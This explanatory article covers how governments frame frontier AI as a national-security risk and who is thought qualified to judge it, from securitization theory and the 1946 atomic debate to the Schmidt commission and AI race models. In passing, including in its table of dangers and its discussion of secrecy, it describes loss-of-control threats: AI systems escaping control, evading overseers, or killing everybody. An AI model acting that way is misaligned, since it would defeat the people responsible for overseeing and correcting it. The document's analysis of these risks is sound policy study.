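# Frontier AI as a national-security issue: how governments frame the risk and who is thought qualified to judge it

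## What a national-security framing does, and what counts as expertise

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and, more loosely, the companies that build them. Since about 2018, governments have increasingly treated these models as a matter of national security, alongside missiles and espionage. A national-security framing presents an issue as a threat to the state or its people, which makes security agencies and powers seem the right ones to deal with it. Officials in many offices instead treat the same models as consumer products, a labour-market problem or a branch of science.

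The framing affects which dangers get attention and which legal powers a government can use. Scientists, company executives, investors, intelligence officials, judges and elected lawmakers usually disagree, and the framing also affects whose judgement prevails.

Even the category "frontier" depends on somebody's judgement. A model that led the field in 2023 is unremarkable in 2026, so any rule for frontier systems needs a dividing line. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 based the line on computing power, requiring developers to report to the government on models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. Engineers can estimate how many operations a training run needs, but the idea that danger begins anywhere near 10^26 was closer to an educated guess. The section of the order that set this threshold took its legal authority from the Defense Production Act, a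 Korean War statute that lets a president direct industry for national defence.

### How an issue becomes a security issue

Political scientists call this kind of shift securitization. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. In the theory, a speaker with some standing, typically a president, a minister or the head of an agency, claims that a threat endangers the survival of something valuable, such as the state or its population (the "referent object"). If an audience accepts the claim, the speaker gains room for what the book calls "emergency measures beyond rules that would otherwise bind" (quoted in E-International Relations' *Racism and the Politics of Fear at the US-Mexico Border*).

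For example, President Trump declared a national emergency at the US border with Mexico in February 2019. He was the speaker, the threat in his account was an invasion of drugs and criminals, and the thing to protect was the country. Congress had just granted $1.375 billion for barriers, far less than he wanted. The exceptional measure was using the declaration to open the way to another $3.6 billion from the military construction budget, for a purpose that Congress had declined to fund in full.

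The audience is harder to identify. Trump's supporters had accepted the threat, but Congress had not, and both houses voted to end the emergency. Trump vetoed their resolution and kept the power. Stritzel (2007), in *Towards a Theory of Securitization*, argues more generally that Buzan and Wæver never settle which audience matters when there are several, or how an observer can tell that it has been convinced. This is a practical difficulty with frontier AI, since the audience may be a Senate committee, a judge or a single procurement officer.

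In *Securitization and Desecuritization*, Wæver compares saying "security" to making a bet or a promise, because in each case saying the words performs the act. An official who calls a development a security issue claims "a special right" to use whatever means are needed to stop it. Wæver warns that because the state and its elites decide when that right applies, people in power can use it to gain control over an issue.

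None of this implies that the danger is imaginary. As Stritzel explains, the theory shifts attention from whether a threat claim is true to what happens because somebody makes it. It describes securitization in the same way whether the danger is real, invented or not yet measurable. This makes cases easier to compare, but it doesn't help an official who has to decide what to do about a particular model and needs to know whether the claim is true.

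Some speakers also start with an advantage because their position lets them define what a threat is. The 1998 book calls them "generally accepted voices of security". *High vs. Low AGI* (2025), which applies the theory to artificial general intelligence (a hypothetical system that could match people at most intellectual work), adds that security agencies can classify information and restrict who takes part in strategic programmes. It also predicts that abstract dangers will be easier to securitize than familiar commercial products, because the public has no experience of its own with which to judge the claim. This prediction comes from theory, and one could as easily argue that people dismiss dangers they have never seen.

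Securitization theory fits routine measures less well. Much of what governments do about AI in the name of security consists of export licences, testing agreements and contract clauses. A later group of scholars, the Paris School, argues that security works largely through such routines. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) similarly argues that securitization explains why AI reached the security agenda but explains little about how different systems of government then act on it.

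Buzan and his colleagues were mostly suspicious of treating issues as matters of security, which they saw as a failure of ordinary politics. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) gives the reasons. Security measures can escape legal and political control, and one state's precautions may alarm another into taking its own, which leaves both less safe. However, ordinary politics may be too slow for a technology that changes every few months, though the strength of this objection depends on the danger being considered.

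### Four dangers under one word

People who call frontier AI a security matter make at least four claims. A rival country, usually China, may get ahead if the government slows its own developers. People may misuse the models, for instance to carry out a cyberattack or make a weapon. A system may act against the intentions of the people who built or run it, which specialists call loss of control. The state may also come to depend on a supplier it cannot command.

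| Claim | What needs protecting | Usual remedy | Agency with the strongest case for the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival may get ahead | The country's military and economic lead | Export controls on chips, public investment, lighter rules at home | Commerce and defence departments |
| People may misuse the models | The public, computer networks, infrastructure | Pre-release testing, limits on access, protection against theft of the models | Testing institutes, cyber and intelligence agencies |
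| A system may escape control | People generally, including the developer's own staff | Containment, incident reports, power to halt training or release | A safety regulator, like those for reactors and aircraft |
| The state may depend on a supplier | The government's freedom to act | Second suppliers, contract terms, domestic capacity, exclusion or compulsion of a company | Procurement offices; industry ministries |

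The remedies conflict. Lighter domestic rules suit people who fear a rival, while people who fear loss of control want a regulator with the power to stop a training run. Export controls may preserve an American lead but also leave other countries reliant on a technology that Washington can withhold. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) covers export controls on frontier AI and the limits of national capability. Restricting a dangerous model to a few trusted customers reduces misuse but makes everyone else more dependent.

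The case for secrecy is also stronger for misuse than for loss of control. Publishing how a model helped someone design a pathogen could assist the next person who wants one, whereas publishing how a model evaded its overseers would mostly help other developers catch the same behaviour, though it might tip off a few people too. Intelligence agencies can contribute on misuse because they know a good deal about foreign governments and criminal groups, but they have no obvious advantage on loss of control. The evidence on loss of control comes from the companies' own machines, and the people best able to interpret it mostly work for those companies or study their models from outside.

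A speaker who says only "national security" leaves all of this out. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that once policymakers equate AI leadership with national security, choices that have several legitimate answers come to look like yes-or-no questions of national survival. It finds this language throughout the submissions that large AI companies made in 2025, when the federal government asked for advice on an AI Action Plan. Amazon, for example, wrote that the country's economic and security interests were best served by "technological dynamism and open markets". So a securitizing move can come from a company with a commercial interest in the remedy, as well as from an official. That interest doesn't make the company wrong, but it is a reason to ask which of the four dangers the company has in mind.

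### Grounds for claiming to know

People claim a say over these dangers on different grounds. Scientists and engineers cite technical knowledge gained from training models, testing them, or proving results about how they learn. Intelligence officials cite their access to secret information. Founders and investors cite their experience of building or funding companies, from which they have learned what a rule would cost and how fast a competitor can move. Elected politicians say that voters chose them to make such decisions.

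These grounds differ in kind, and people can easily exploit confusion between them. Secret information may be excellent, but outsiders can't check it, and it usually concerns what foreign actors intend rather than what a model can do. People with business experience also have a financial stake. Election gives politicians the authority to decide but not the knowledge, which is why they have advisers. Judges' authority comes from the law, though they often accept the executive's view once it invokes national security, a practice lawyers call judicial deference.

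The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans offer the most useful vocabulary for sorting such claims, in a 2002 article on the "third wave" of science studies and the book *Rethinking Expertise* (2007). They distinguish contributory expertise, knowing enough to do the work of a field, from interactional expertise, knowing enough to discuss the field competently with the people who do that work. Collins himself had interactional expertise in gravitational-wave physics. After decades among physicists in the field, he could not have built or run a detector, but when physicists compared his written answers to technical questions with those of a gravitational-wave physicist, they could not reliably tell which were his.

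Contributory expertise does not require a degree. Collins and Evans reinterpret Brian Wynne's study of sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, after radioactive rain from Chernobyl fell on their hills in 1986. Government scientists expected the contamination to pass within weeks, but their assumptions held only for clay soils, not upland peat. The farmers knew how their sheep grazed and how the land behaved, and the scientists largely ignored them. Collins and Evans consider the farmers experts despite their lack of formal qualifications. The example supports listening to some people who are not scientists, but not to everybody, since the farmers' expertise covered only their farms.

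Judging the risks of frontier AI takes expertise from several fields. A researcher who trains large models has contributory expertise in that work, but judging whether a model would help a terrorist grow a virus also requires virologists, and probably someone who has studied terrorists. An investor who has sat on the boards of AI companies for a decade may have good interactional expertise in machine learning but contributory expertise only in finance. Such an investor can ask sharp questions and be a valuable go-between, but a senator could mistake him for someone who has done the technical work.

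The philosopher Benjamin Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, distinguishes experts from epistemic authorities. An expert must meet an absolute standard, which is to know more about a subject than most people in the community. An epistemic authority only has to know more than the person relying on them, and be able and willing to help. A well-read aide can therefore be an authority for a senator without being an expert. Much of what is called expert advice in politics may come from authorities who are not experts.

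### Dahl's case against guardians

In *Controlling Nuclear Weapons: Democracy versus Guardianship* (1985), the American political scientist Robert Dahl asked whether a government should let experts decide, even if it could find the right ones. He used "guardianship" to mean rule by a small elite with the knowledge to see the public good and the virtue to pursue it, an idea that goes back to Plato. He chose nuclear weapons as the strongest case for such rule because hardly any other policy issue is as complex and no other could affect so many people.

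Dahl (1985) starts with morality in *Las armas nucleares*, a lecture he gave in Santiago de Chile, based on his book. Nuclear policy forces a government to decide whether it may threaten an act that would be monstrous to carry out, which targets it may aim at, and whether surrender could ever be better than fighting on. Training in weapons or strategy does not prepare anyone for these questions, and Dahl suspects it may dull sensitivity to them.

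He then argues that technical knowledge is less solid than outsiders think. Specialists are often ignorant of neighbouring fields, no single science covers everything a policy needs, and expert advice often rests on unexamined assumptions about how the world works. For example, the United States fitted its missiles with several warheads that could each hit a separate target. Critics relying only on common sense predicted that the Soviet Union would do the same, which it did, and by the time of the lecture the Pentagon was suggesting that both sides return to single warheads. He also notes that as late as 1982 the warning centre of the North American air defence command lacked a reliable emergency power supply.

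Dahl considered virtue last. He conceded that officials also abuse delegated authority, but noted that voters can take it back. Under guardianship, the people would have given up their authority permanently, and their only remedy would be revolution. He knew of no satisfactory method for choosing guardians or removing bad ones.

Schaefer (1986), in *Review of Controlling Nuclear Weapons*, reports that Dahl accepts the need for better-informed bodies to take some decisions on the public's behalf, but denies that they have any superior capacity for moral choice. Dahl's remedy was to inform citizens better, which he thought modern communications made feasible. In 2026, that looks like the weakest part of his argument.

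Dahl considers the reply that the people in charge of nuclear weapons are merely poor guardians and that a country could train better ones. That would not solve his problem of how to select them. A stronger reply, which Van Buuren sets out in *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* before testing it, is that ballistic missiles leave only minutes between detection and impact, too little time for a legislature to debate, so one person must be able to decide. On this view, foreign policy in general also requires speed and sometimes secrecy, and a democracy that insists on neither may not survive.

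Van Buuren finds that the reply applies to fewer cases than its defenders suppose. Speed matters for retaliation, when missiles are already in the air, but the United States estimated in 1985 that it would have two or three days after a Soviet attack on Europe to decide whether to use nuclear weapons first. In her analysis, much of the secrecy and concentration of power follows from assumptions about strategy that governments could change. She grants that nobody can exercise adequate democratic control over a nuclear war once it has begun.

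Her distinction applies well to AI. Someone may have to cut off a runaway system within the hour, which leaves no time for a vote. Decisions to release a model, sign a contract or license a shipment of chips take weeks or months, so the appeal to speed needs much more proof in these cases than it usually gets. The appeal to secrecy is stronger here, because some test results would show an attacker what to do. But information withheld from the public can still be disclosed to a court or a legislative committee.

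Another objection to Dahl, which doesn't depend on politics, is that if an authority reliably outperforms you, mixing your own opinion into its judgment will only make you wrong more often. Lange calls this the track-record argument, and philosophers made it about human authorities before he examined it for machines. It is a good argument where a track record exists, but nobody has one for AI disasters that have never happened. Dahl also cites a survey of forecasting research which found that expertise brought little benefit in predicting change.

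### How likely, and how much is too much

Dahl's argument depends on splitting a judgement about danger into a question of fact and a question of value. Some people can judge better than others how likely and how large the harm is, but no qualification settles what risk is acceptable, or for whom.

He illustrates this with a choice between two strategies. The first offers a substantial chance of avoiding nuclear war indefinitely, but if war comes, virtually the whole American population dies. The second makes war more likely, but the war would kill perhaps a quarter of the population. Two analysts could agree on every number and still choose different strategies without either making an error.

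The same holds for a model. Even if all the testers agreed that its release would speed up medical research by a year and add a one-in-a-thousand chance of a catastrophic attack, they would not have established whether to release it. Much would depend on who carries the risk. Customers and shareholders would get most of the early benefit, but an epidemic would reach people who had never used the product. Van Buuren similarly points out that a nuclear war would affect people all over the world, most of whom have no vote in the country that decides.

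In practice the two questions are hard to separate. Dahl describes an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in which a disease threatens six hundred lives. One programme will save two hundred people for certain, and the other has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving no one. Most subjects chose the certain option. When the experimenters reworded the same choice, most took the gamble, and sophisticated subjects switched as readily as naive ones. Whoever drafts a briefing can therefore influence the decision without writing anything false. An expert also has to decide how much evidence justifies an alarm, and that depends partly on whether she thinks a false alarm or a missed disaster is the worse mistake. So the separation works best as a rule that speakers say which question they are answering.

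### Who should control the atom, 1945–46

American politicians had to settle these questions once before, for atomic energy, and did so in about ten months. In October 1945, two months after Hiroshima, Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced a bill that the War Department had drafted. It would have put atomic energy under a part-time commission and a powerful administrator, allowed serving military officers to hold these posts, and imposed heavy penalties for breaches of secrecy. May's committee planned to finish its hearings in a day.

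Many scientists from the wartime bomb project opposed the War Department's bill. Leo Szilard, Harold Urey and others went to Washington, gave interviews and lobbied Congress, and the younger scientists formed an association that became the Federation of American Scientists. They were competent to judge their factual claim that military secrecy would cripple research, but their belief that civilians should control atomic energy in peacetime was a conviction that any citizen could share or reject. But three of the most eminent scientists, Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence, at first backed the bill.

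Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill in December that proposed a commission of five full-time civilians. After news broke in February 1946 of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, the Senate added a military liaison committee and tightened the section on information, changing its title from "Dissemination" to "Control". President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946. The act put civilians in charge of the commission, but it also created a category called restricted data, which covered nearly everything about weapons and fissile material by default, no matter who had worked it out. It allowed the death penalty for passing on such data with intent to injure the United States.

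A new Joint Committee on Atomic Energy gave some members of Congress access to the secrets, but the public learned very little. In a 1953 collection he edited on the subject, Dahl wrote that secrecy had concentrated control over enormous decisions in a few hands. In a passage that Arms Control Wonk's *The Well-Read Wonk on Democracy & the Bomb* (2016) reprints, he called it "a kind of indigestible element in the operation of American democratic politics". The agency's label had mattered less than the scientists hoped, and less than the rules about who could see what.

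Writers on AI often compare it to nuclear technology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) surveys these comparisons, including a proposal called "Chips for Peace", modeled on President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace". The comparison fails on ownership. In 1946 the US government already owned the laboratories, the plants and the uranium, and people disagreed about which part of the government should run them. Private companies own frontier AI, employ most of the people who understand it, and sell it to the public as well as to the army. An official who wants to judge a model must usually first ask its maker for access.

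Still, the quarrel over the atom turned on four questions, and the later ones over frontier AI turn on them too:

1. What danger did people name?
2. What power did they claim in its name?
3. Who judged the danger, and on what grounds?
4. Who could check that judgement?

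## The race with China: from Eric Schmidt's commission to the call for a Manhattan Project

Section 1051 of the annual defence authorisation act, which President Trump signed on 13 August 2018, created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Congress asked it how the United States could "advance the development" of AI to meet its security and defence needs. Lawmakers feared that a rival would get ahead, and their question implied that the country needed more AI, though they also asked the commission to consider ethics and the risks of military use.

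### A commission of practitioners

The commission had fifteen members. According to HSToday, a news site on homeland security, Congress appointed twelve of them, the secretary of defense two and the secretary of commerce one. AIwire's *U.S. Moves to Get AI House in Order* (2019) puts the initial funding at $10 million. EPIC, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a group that campaigns for privacy and open government, listed the members and their jobs as of December 2019:

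| Background | Members |
|---|---|
| Chair | Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google |
| Large technology companies | Safra Catz (Oracle), Andy Jassy (Amazon Web Services), Eric Horvitz (Microsoft), Andrew Moore (Google) |
| Investment firms | Chris Darby (In-Q-Tel, which invests on behalf of US intelligence agencies), Gilman Louie (Alsop Louie Partners) |
| Universities and research institutes | Steve Chien, Ken Ford, José-Marie Griffiths, William Mark, Jason Matheny |
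| Former officials | Robert Work (vice chair, once deputy secretary of defense), Katharina McFarland, Mignon Clyburn |

No sitting politician served on the commission. Senator Mark Warner had nominated a fellow senator, Martin Heinrich, but Inside Defense reports that Warner withdrew the nomination and appointed Darby instead.

In Collins and Evans's terms, several members had contributory expertise in AI. Horvitz ran Microsoft's research laboratories, and Chien led the AI group at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which builds spacecraft for NASA. Schmidt was a computer scientist by training, but he was best known for running Google from 2001 to 2011. He knew how to build a technology company, which is useful for advising a government on buying technology but less useful for predicting what the Chinese leadership will do.

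The commissioners unanimously approved their final report and submitted it on 1 March 2021, according to Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021). In their opening letter, Schmidt and Work warned that America was not prepared to defend itself or compete in the AI era. The commissioners thought China could overtake the United States within a decade if current trends continued. They wanted the country to be "AI-ready" by 2025 and asked the government to spend $40 billion, which they called a "modest down payment". They also proposed a Digital Service Academy to train government technologists, and according to VentureBeat they wanted the intelligence agencies to fully automate many tasks by 2030.

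EPIC, a critic, credits the commissioners with proposing safeguards in their report: risk assessments for federal AI systems, an independent auditor and stronger powers for the government's privacy oversight board. But the commissioners did not ask Congress for binding limits on how agencies could use AI, and they declined to support a ban on autonomous weapons.

Much of the commission's influence came before the final report. The commissioners sent recommendations to Congress as they finished them, often with draft legislation attached, and NSCAI's *Final Report* notes that lawmakers had already included a number of them in the defence act for fiscal 2021. That act gave the Pentagon a steering committee on emerging technology and set up a task force to plan a national computing resource for AI researchers. It also authorised federal support for chip factories, which Congress funded in 2022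 through the CHIPS and Science Act. In September 2021 the commission claimed on Twitter to have inspired hundreds of bills. That probably overstates its role, and the chip subsidies had many other backers, but few advisory bodies can point to as much legislation.

Almost all of this power was ordinary, consisting of budgets, hiring rules and committees. Although the commissioners had described a contest for the country's future, they mostly asked for appropriations. This fits the Paris School's account of security as routine better than it fits a theory about emergency measures.

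### Opening the meetings

The commission met in private during its first year. It held dozens of plenary and working-group sessions and heard more than a hundred briefings, but told the public little about them. In February and September 2019, EPIC asked for records and for access to the meetings. It got neither, and sued on 27 September.

Two laws were at issue. The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request existing documents from a federal agency. The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires bodies that advise the government to announce their meetings in advance, open them to the public and publish their papers. The government first argued that the commission was not an agency and so did not have to release documents. Judge Trevor McFadden rejected that argument in December 2019. In a passage that EPIC (2019) reprinted, he compared the government's invitation not to read the statute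 literally to "a stranger offering candy to a child". He ruled that the Freedom of Information Act applied because it covers any "establishment" in the executive branch, and Congress had used that word for the commission.

The government then changed its position and argued that if the commission was an agency, it could not also be an advisory committee. McFadden rejected this too, in the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2020). He compared the commission to the Roman god Janus, with one face turned to past records and the other to future meetings. But he dismissed EPIC's claims under a third statute, the Administrative Procedure Act, because the commissioners could only advise, and the act applies to bodies with substantial authority of their own, such as the power to make final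 and binding decisions.

The rulings made the commission's work more public. By the time of the final report, the commissioners had held five public plenary sessions totaling about fifteen hours, released more than 2,500 pages in response to requests, and posted over 700 pages of drafts for comment. In the report's preface they name transparency as one of their two guiding principles, though they had opened their meetings after a judge ordered them to. The two sides settled in July 2021, as Bloomberg Law's *Artificial Intelligence Commission Records Dispute Resolved* (2021) reports, three months before the commission's mandate ran out.

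The documents show the commissioners hearing the race argument and passing it on. One outside group gave them a presentation that described American AI policy as direct competition with China and warned that the United States was slow to adopt the technology. In an email that EPIC (2021) obtained, Schmidt suggested that a commission paper discuss semiconductors. He wrote that the leading manufacturer was TSMC in Taiwan, and he thought the United States needed a disaster plan in case its overseas chip supply was cut off. His advice was sensible, and within a few years it was close to conventional wisdom in Washington.

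McFadden decided only what the commissioners had to disclose, so he never had to consider whether their view of China was sensible. A court can check a procedure like this without knowing anything about AI, and outsiders can then use the disclosed material to check the rest.

### Who stood to gain

In *Playing Both Sides*, EPIC lawyer Ben Winters (2022) objected that the commission included executives of Google, Oracle and Amazon, which regularly compete for defence contracts and would profit from its recommendations. He was most critical of the chair, Schmidt, who was an early and substantial investor in Rebellion Defense, which builds AI for the military, and also had money in other AI firms. Schmidt's financial disclosure form ran to 38 pages, far more than his colleagues' forms, and the government withheld all of it.

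The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, reported that Schmidt had pursued personal and business ties with China's AI industry while warning policymakers about it. It also reported that he had asked the commission's staff to help him find people to meet on a personal trip, although federal ethics rules bar officials from using staff time for private purposes. The group's *Working the Refs* traces his part in the chip legislation and argues that his investments could benefit from it.

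None of this proves that Schmidt shaped his advice to benefit his investments. He may own shares in defence companies because he believes what he tells Congress about defence. But outsiders could not examine the disclosure form, so they had to trust the official who withheld it. Having fifteen commissioners helped less than it might seem, because the members from the four large companies would all gain from higher government spending on AI and, even as rivals for contracts, had little reason to argue that the contracts were unnecessary.

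In a May 2023 NBC interview about regulation, Schmidt gave the usual defence of such arrangements: "There's no way a non-industry person can understand what's possible" (Fortune, 2023). He wanted the leading companies to agree on limits among themselves because he thought government rules would come too early and be too restrictive.

Schmidt had a point, since by then companies trained nearly all of the largest models and few officials had ever worked on one. But a third of his own commission came from universities and research institutes, so he had spent three years among people outside the industry who understood the subject. Congress could also have questioned company executives in public as witnesses and left the recommendations to people with less to gain. And even someone who knew exactly what AI can do would not know from that how much risk the public should accept, as Dahl argued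 about the generals.

After the commission closed in October 2021, Schmidt, Work and its executive director, Ylli Bajraktari, set up a private successor, the Special Competitive Studies Project, with money from a Schmidt family fund. Because the project is a private charity, the laws that EPIC had used do not apply to it.

### From staying ahead to a Manhattan Project

Schmidt's commission had wanted the United States to lead in a technology with thousands of uses. "Situational Awareness", a series of essays Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024, instead described a race to be the first to build superintelligence.

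Aschenbrenner was in his early twenties and had worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. OpenAI dismissed him that April, accusing him of leaking information. He replied that he had shared a harmless document with outside researchers and that the company had resented his warnings about its poor security. He was starting an investment firm to bet on the developments he predicted. So he had a little contributory expertise in AI safety research, no special knowledge of China, and a financial interest in being believed.

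He writes that OpenAI's models went from the level of a preschool child to that of a bright high-school pupil between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023. He attributes this to more computing power, which grew about threefold a year, to better algorithms, which contributed roughly as much, and to techniques that let models use more of the ability they already had. If these trends continue, he expects another jump of the same size by about 2027, producing systems that can do the work of an AI researcher. A company could then run huge numbers of copies and make a decade of progress in a year. He argues that the resulting superintelligence, a system far more capable than any person, would give whoever controlled it a decisive military advantage.

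Aschenbrenner concluded from this that no private company should be in charge. He argued that the companies could not protect their models from Chinese spies, and that Beijing would make an extraordinary effort once its leaders understood the stakes. He expected the US government to take over the work in some form by 2027 or 2028, and called the result "the Project".

Anyone could test the first steps by waiting to see whether the models improved. The claim about China was a forecast of what a government would do once it changed its mind, which it had not yet done, and nothing in Aschenbrenner's experience made him a better judge of that than an ordinary reader of the news.

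Five months later, on 19 November 2024, an official body made the call in its annual report. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000, has twelve members chosen by congressional leaders of both parties. In the first of its 32 recommendations, it asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence, or AGI. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, quotes the commissioners as defining AGI as systems that are at least as good as people in every cognitive domain and would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". The commissioners wanted the executive branch to have broad authority to sign multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. They also wanted the Pentagon to give the companies' orders its highest priority rating, which puts a buyer at the front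 of the queue for scarce goods. That power comes from the Defense Production Act, the Korean War law that Biden used for his reporting rule.

The commissioners were qualified to judge Chinese trade and military policy, but they relied on others for AI, and their evidence was thin for so large a proposal. InformationWeek's *The New Cold War* quotes their finding that Chinese models were close behind the leading American ones and that the gap was "quickly closing". They judged the two countries "neck and neck" overall, with the lead varying by technology. This is evidence that Chinese companies build good models, but not that the Chinese government was running a crash programme to build AGI, which is what would make a Manhattan Project urgent.

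Jacob Helberg, a commissioner, gave Reuters a more general reason, that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change have often shifted the balance of power. There are historical examples of this, but they don't show that a state programme is the best way to be first. Helberg also advised the chief executive of Palantir, a defence company that sold software to the state.

### The objection from the former chairman

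In March 2025 Schmidt, Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang published "Superintelligence Strategy", a paper opposing a Manhattan Project for AI. Hendrycks, a machine-learning researcher, directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco. Wang was then head of Scale AI, which prepared training data for AI companies and held Pentagon contracts. The paper drew attention partly because neither Schmidt nor Wang could be called soft on China.

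They object that people who propose a Manhattan Project assume China would watch the United States build a decisive weapon and do nothing. If Chinese leaders believed that an American superintelligence could end their rule, or escape control and kill everybody, they would have a strong reason to stop it. They could hack the training run, recruit insiders or, in the extreme, attack the data centres. The United States could not hide the project, because a large data centre is visible from space and needs as much electricity as a city.

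"Superintelligence Strategy" calls this standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and argues that states should accept it as a form of deterrence. It recommends that Washington keep chips and dangerous models away from terrorists and hostile states. It doesn't propose a halt, and recommends competing with China by making more chips at home and using AI widely in the armed forces.

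Their alternative, a threat to sabotage, works only if each side can tell when the other is close to superintelligence and both understand what would provoke an attack. Unlike a missile launch, an algorithmic advance inside a company may leave no outward sign. A government that feared it had missed such an advance might strike too early.

Congress has done much less than the US-China commissioners asked. Axios (2025) interviewed two of them in February 2025 and found broad support in both parties for outcompeting China. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")*, part of the annual defence act, requires the secretary of defense to set up a committee on "advanced artificial intelligence capabilities" by 1 April 2026. President Trump borrowed the Manhattan Project comparison in November 2025 when he launched the Genesis Mission, an effort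 to speed up scientific research using AI and government laboratories, but he did not make AGI its goal. Private companies continued to build the largest models with investors' money.

### The race as a game

People who argue for racing and people who argue for caution often agree that a race is dangerous but disagree about whether one country can safely stay out of it. A small game with invented numbers illustrates the disagreement.

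Two states are developing advanced AI, and each can rush or take care. Winning the race is worth 10, an even race is worth 5 to each side, and losing is worth 0. If only one side rushes, it wins. Otherwise, they finish even. If either side rushes, it can also cause an accident, such as a system escaping control, which lowers both sides' payoffs by 20 no matter who caused it. There is no risk of an accident if both take care.

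Suppose the risk of an accident is 10% when one side rushes and 20% when both do. A state that rushes against a careful rival can expect 10 minus 10% of 20, or 8. If both rush, each can expect 5 minus 20% of 20, or 1. The table shows one state's expected results at these risks and at risks three times as high.

| Risk of an accident | Rival careful, take care | Rival careful, rush | Rival rushes, take care | Rival rushes, rush |
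|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% if one rushes, 20% if both do | 5 | 8 | −2 | 1 |
| 30% if one rushes, 60% if both do | 5 | 4 | −6 | −7 |

In the first row, rushing is better whatever the rival does, because 8 is more than 5 and 1 is more than −2. Both states therefore rush and get 1 each, when they could have had 5 each by taking care. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. In the second row, caution is better whatever the rival does, so each state has reason to be cautious even without a treaty.

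If the risk always doubles when both sides rush, the better policy changes when the risk of rushing alone reaches 25%. Two advisers could agree about China, the value of winning and the harm of an accident, and still recommend opposite policies because one puts that risk at 20% and the other at 30%. Nobody can measure it today, and researchers who have spent their careers on the question give estimates ranging from negligible to more likely than not. Politicians who talk about winning seldom mention this risk, though the policy depends on it.

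The situation gets worse when the two governments disagree. If one believes the first row and the other the second, the less worried government rushes ahead while its rival holds back. It then wins the race and exposes both countries to a danger its rival considers intolerable.

### What a model of the race adds

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman studied a richer version in "Racing to the Precipice", which Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute published in 2013. In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has some level of skill and chooses how much safety work to do. Safety work slows a team down, but the less of it the winner has done, the more likely a disaster is. The model also includes enmity, which is how bad a team thinks a rival's victory would be, from no worse than its own victory to as bad as the disaster itself.

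More teams and more enmity between them can both make disaster more likely. Surprisingly, the danger also tends to grow when the teams know more about each other's abilities. A team that knows a rival is close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead, which it has less reason to do when it can't tell how close the rival is.

In a race between two teams with full knowledge of each other, the leader can do only so much safety work before the follower would rather skimp on safety and overtake it. That limit equals the leader's advantage divided by the teams' enmity, meaning how bad each considers the other's victory compared with a disaster. If the advantage is worth 20% of full safety and each team considers the other's victory as bad as a disaster, the leader does only 20% of the possible safety work, and the model gives an 80% chance of disaster. If each considers the other's victory half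 as bad as a disaster, the leader does 40% and the chance falls to 60%.

These figures come from the model's assumptions and are not predictions about real countries. But officials who publicly say that China is neck and neck with the United States, and that its victory would be a catastrophe, are describing the conditions under which the leader in the model takes the least care. The same formula also supports Aschenbrenner's argument that a two-year lead would leave room for safety work that a two-month lead would not. In the model, a longer lead allows more safety if the leader chooses to use it that way.

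### Is a lead worth the price?

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, criticizes a narrower version of the race argument in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. He accepts that AI poses real security problems but questions whether loosening the rules would solve them. He thinks the case for doing so depends on three assumptions, that a burst of speed will produce a lasting lead, that regulation slows developers down enough to matter, and that winning the race will make the country safer on balance.

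He cites Stanford University's AI Index as evidence against a lasting lead. On a popular ranking in which users compare chatbots' answers, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. The gap narrowed even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity as China and, in 2024, attracted $109 billion of private AI investment to China's $9.3 billion. Ideas spread through published research, freely available models and people who change jobs. But users' preferences between chatbots are a poor measure of military value, and the figures measure how quickly China caught up with models that Americans had already shown to be possible.

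On the second point, he notes that China regulates too. Its 2023 rules for generative AI required security assessments, and the search company Baidu waited about six months for approval to release its chatbot. American politicians who say China has no AI rules are therefore wrong, although those rules mostly concern political content. His evidence that regulation can speed up innovation is weaker. Much of it comes from other fields, such as car emissions and British financial technology. Financial firms that tested products under a regulator's supervision later raised more money, but they may have been better firms to begin with.

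His third argument is that speed without safeguards makes a country less safe, partly because a rival that can steal or copy the winner's model doesn't need to win the race. As an example, he writes that the weights of Llama 3, the numbers that make up the model, leaked within days, but Meta published that model on purpose. The model that leaked was Meta's first LLaMA, in March 2023. His general point still holds, and Aschenbrenner makes it too, though he concludes that the government should lock down the laboratories.

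Abiri's best evidence on how the argument works in politics comes from the companies' submissions on the AI Action Plan. OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" and said that state laws could weaken national security. Google asked for federal law to override state rules on frontier models, a request that later became a political fight. Anthropic asked the government to remove barriers to rapid AI deployment and to develop the ability to test powerful models quickly for security risks. All three companies cited competition with China but asked for somewhat different things, each of which suited the company that asked. The submissions show that this competition by itself settles very little about what a government should do, though they don't establish whether the executives believed what they wrote.

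### The best case for racing

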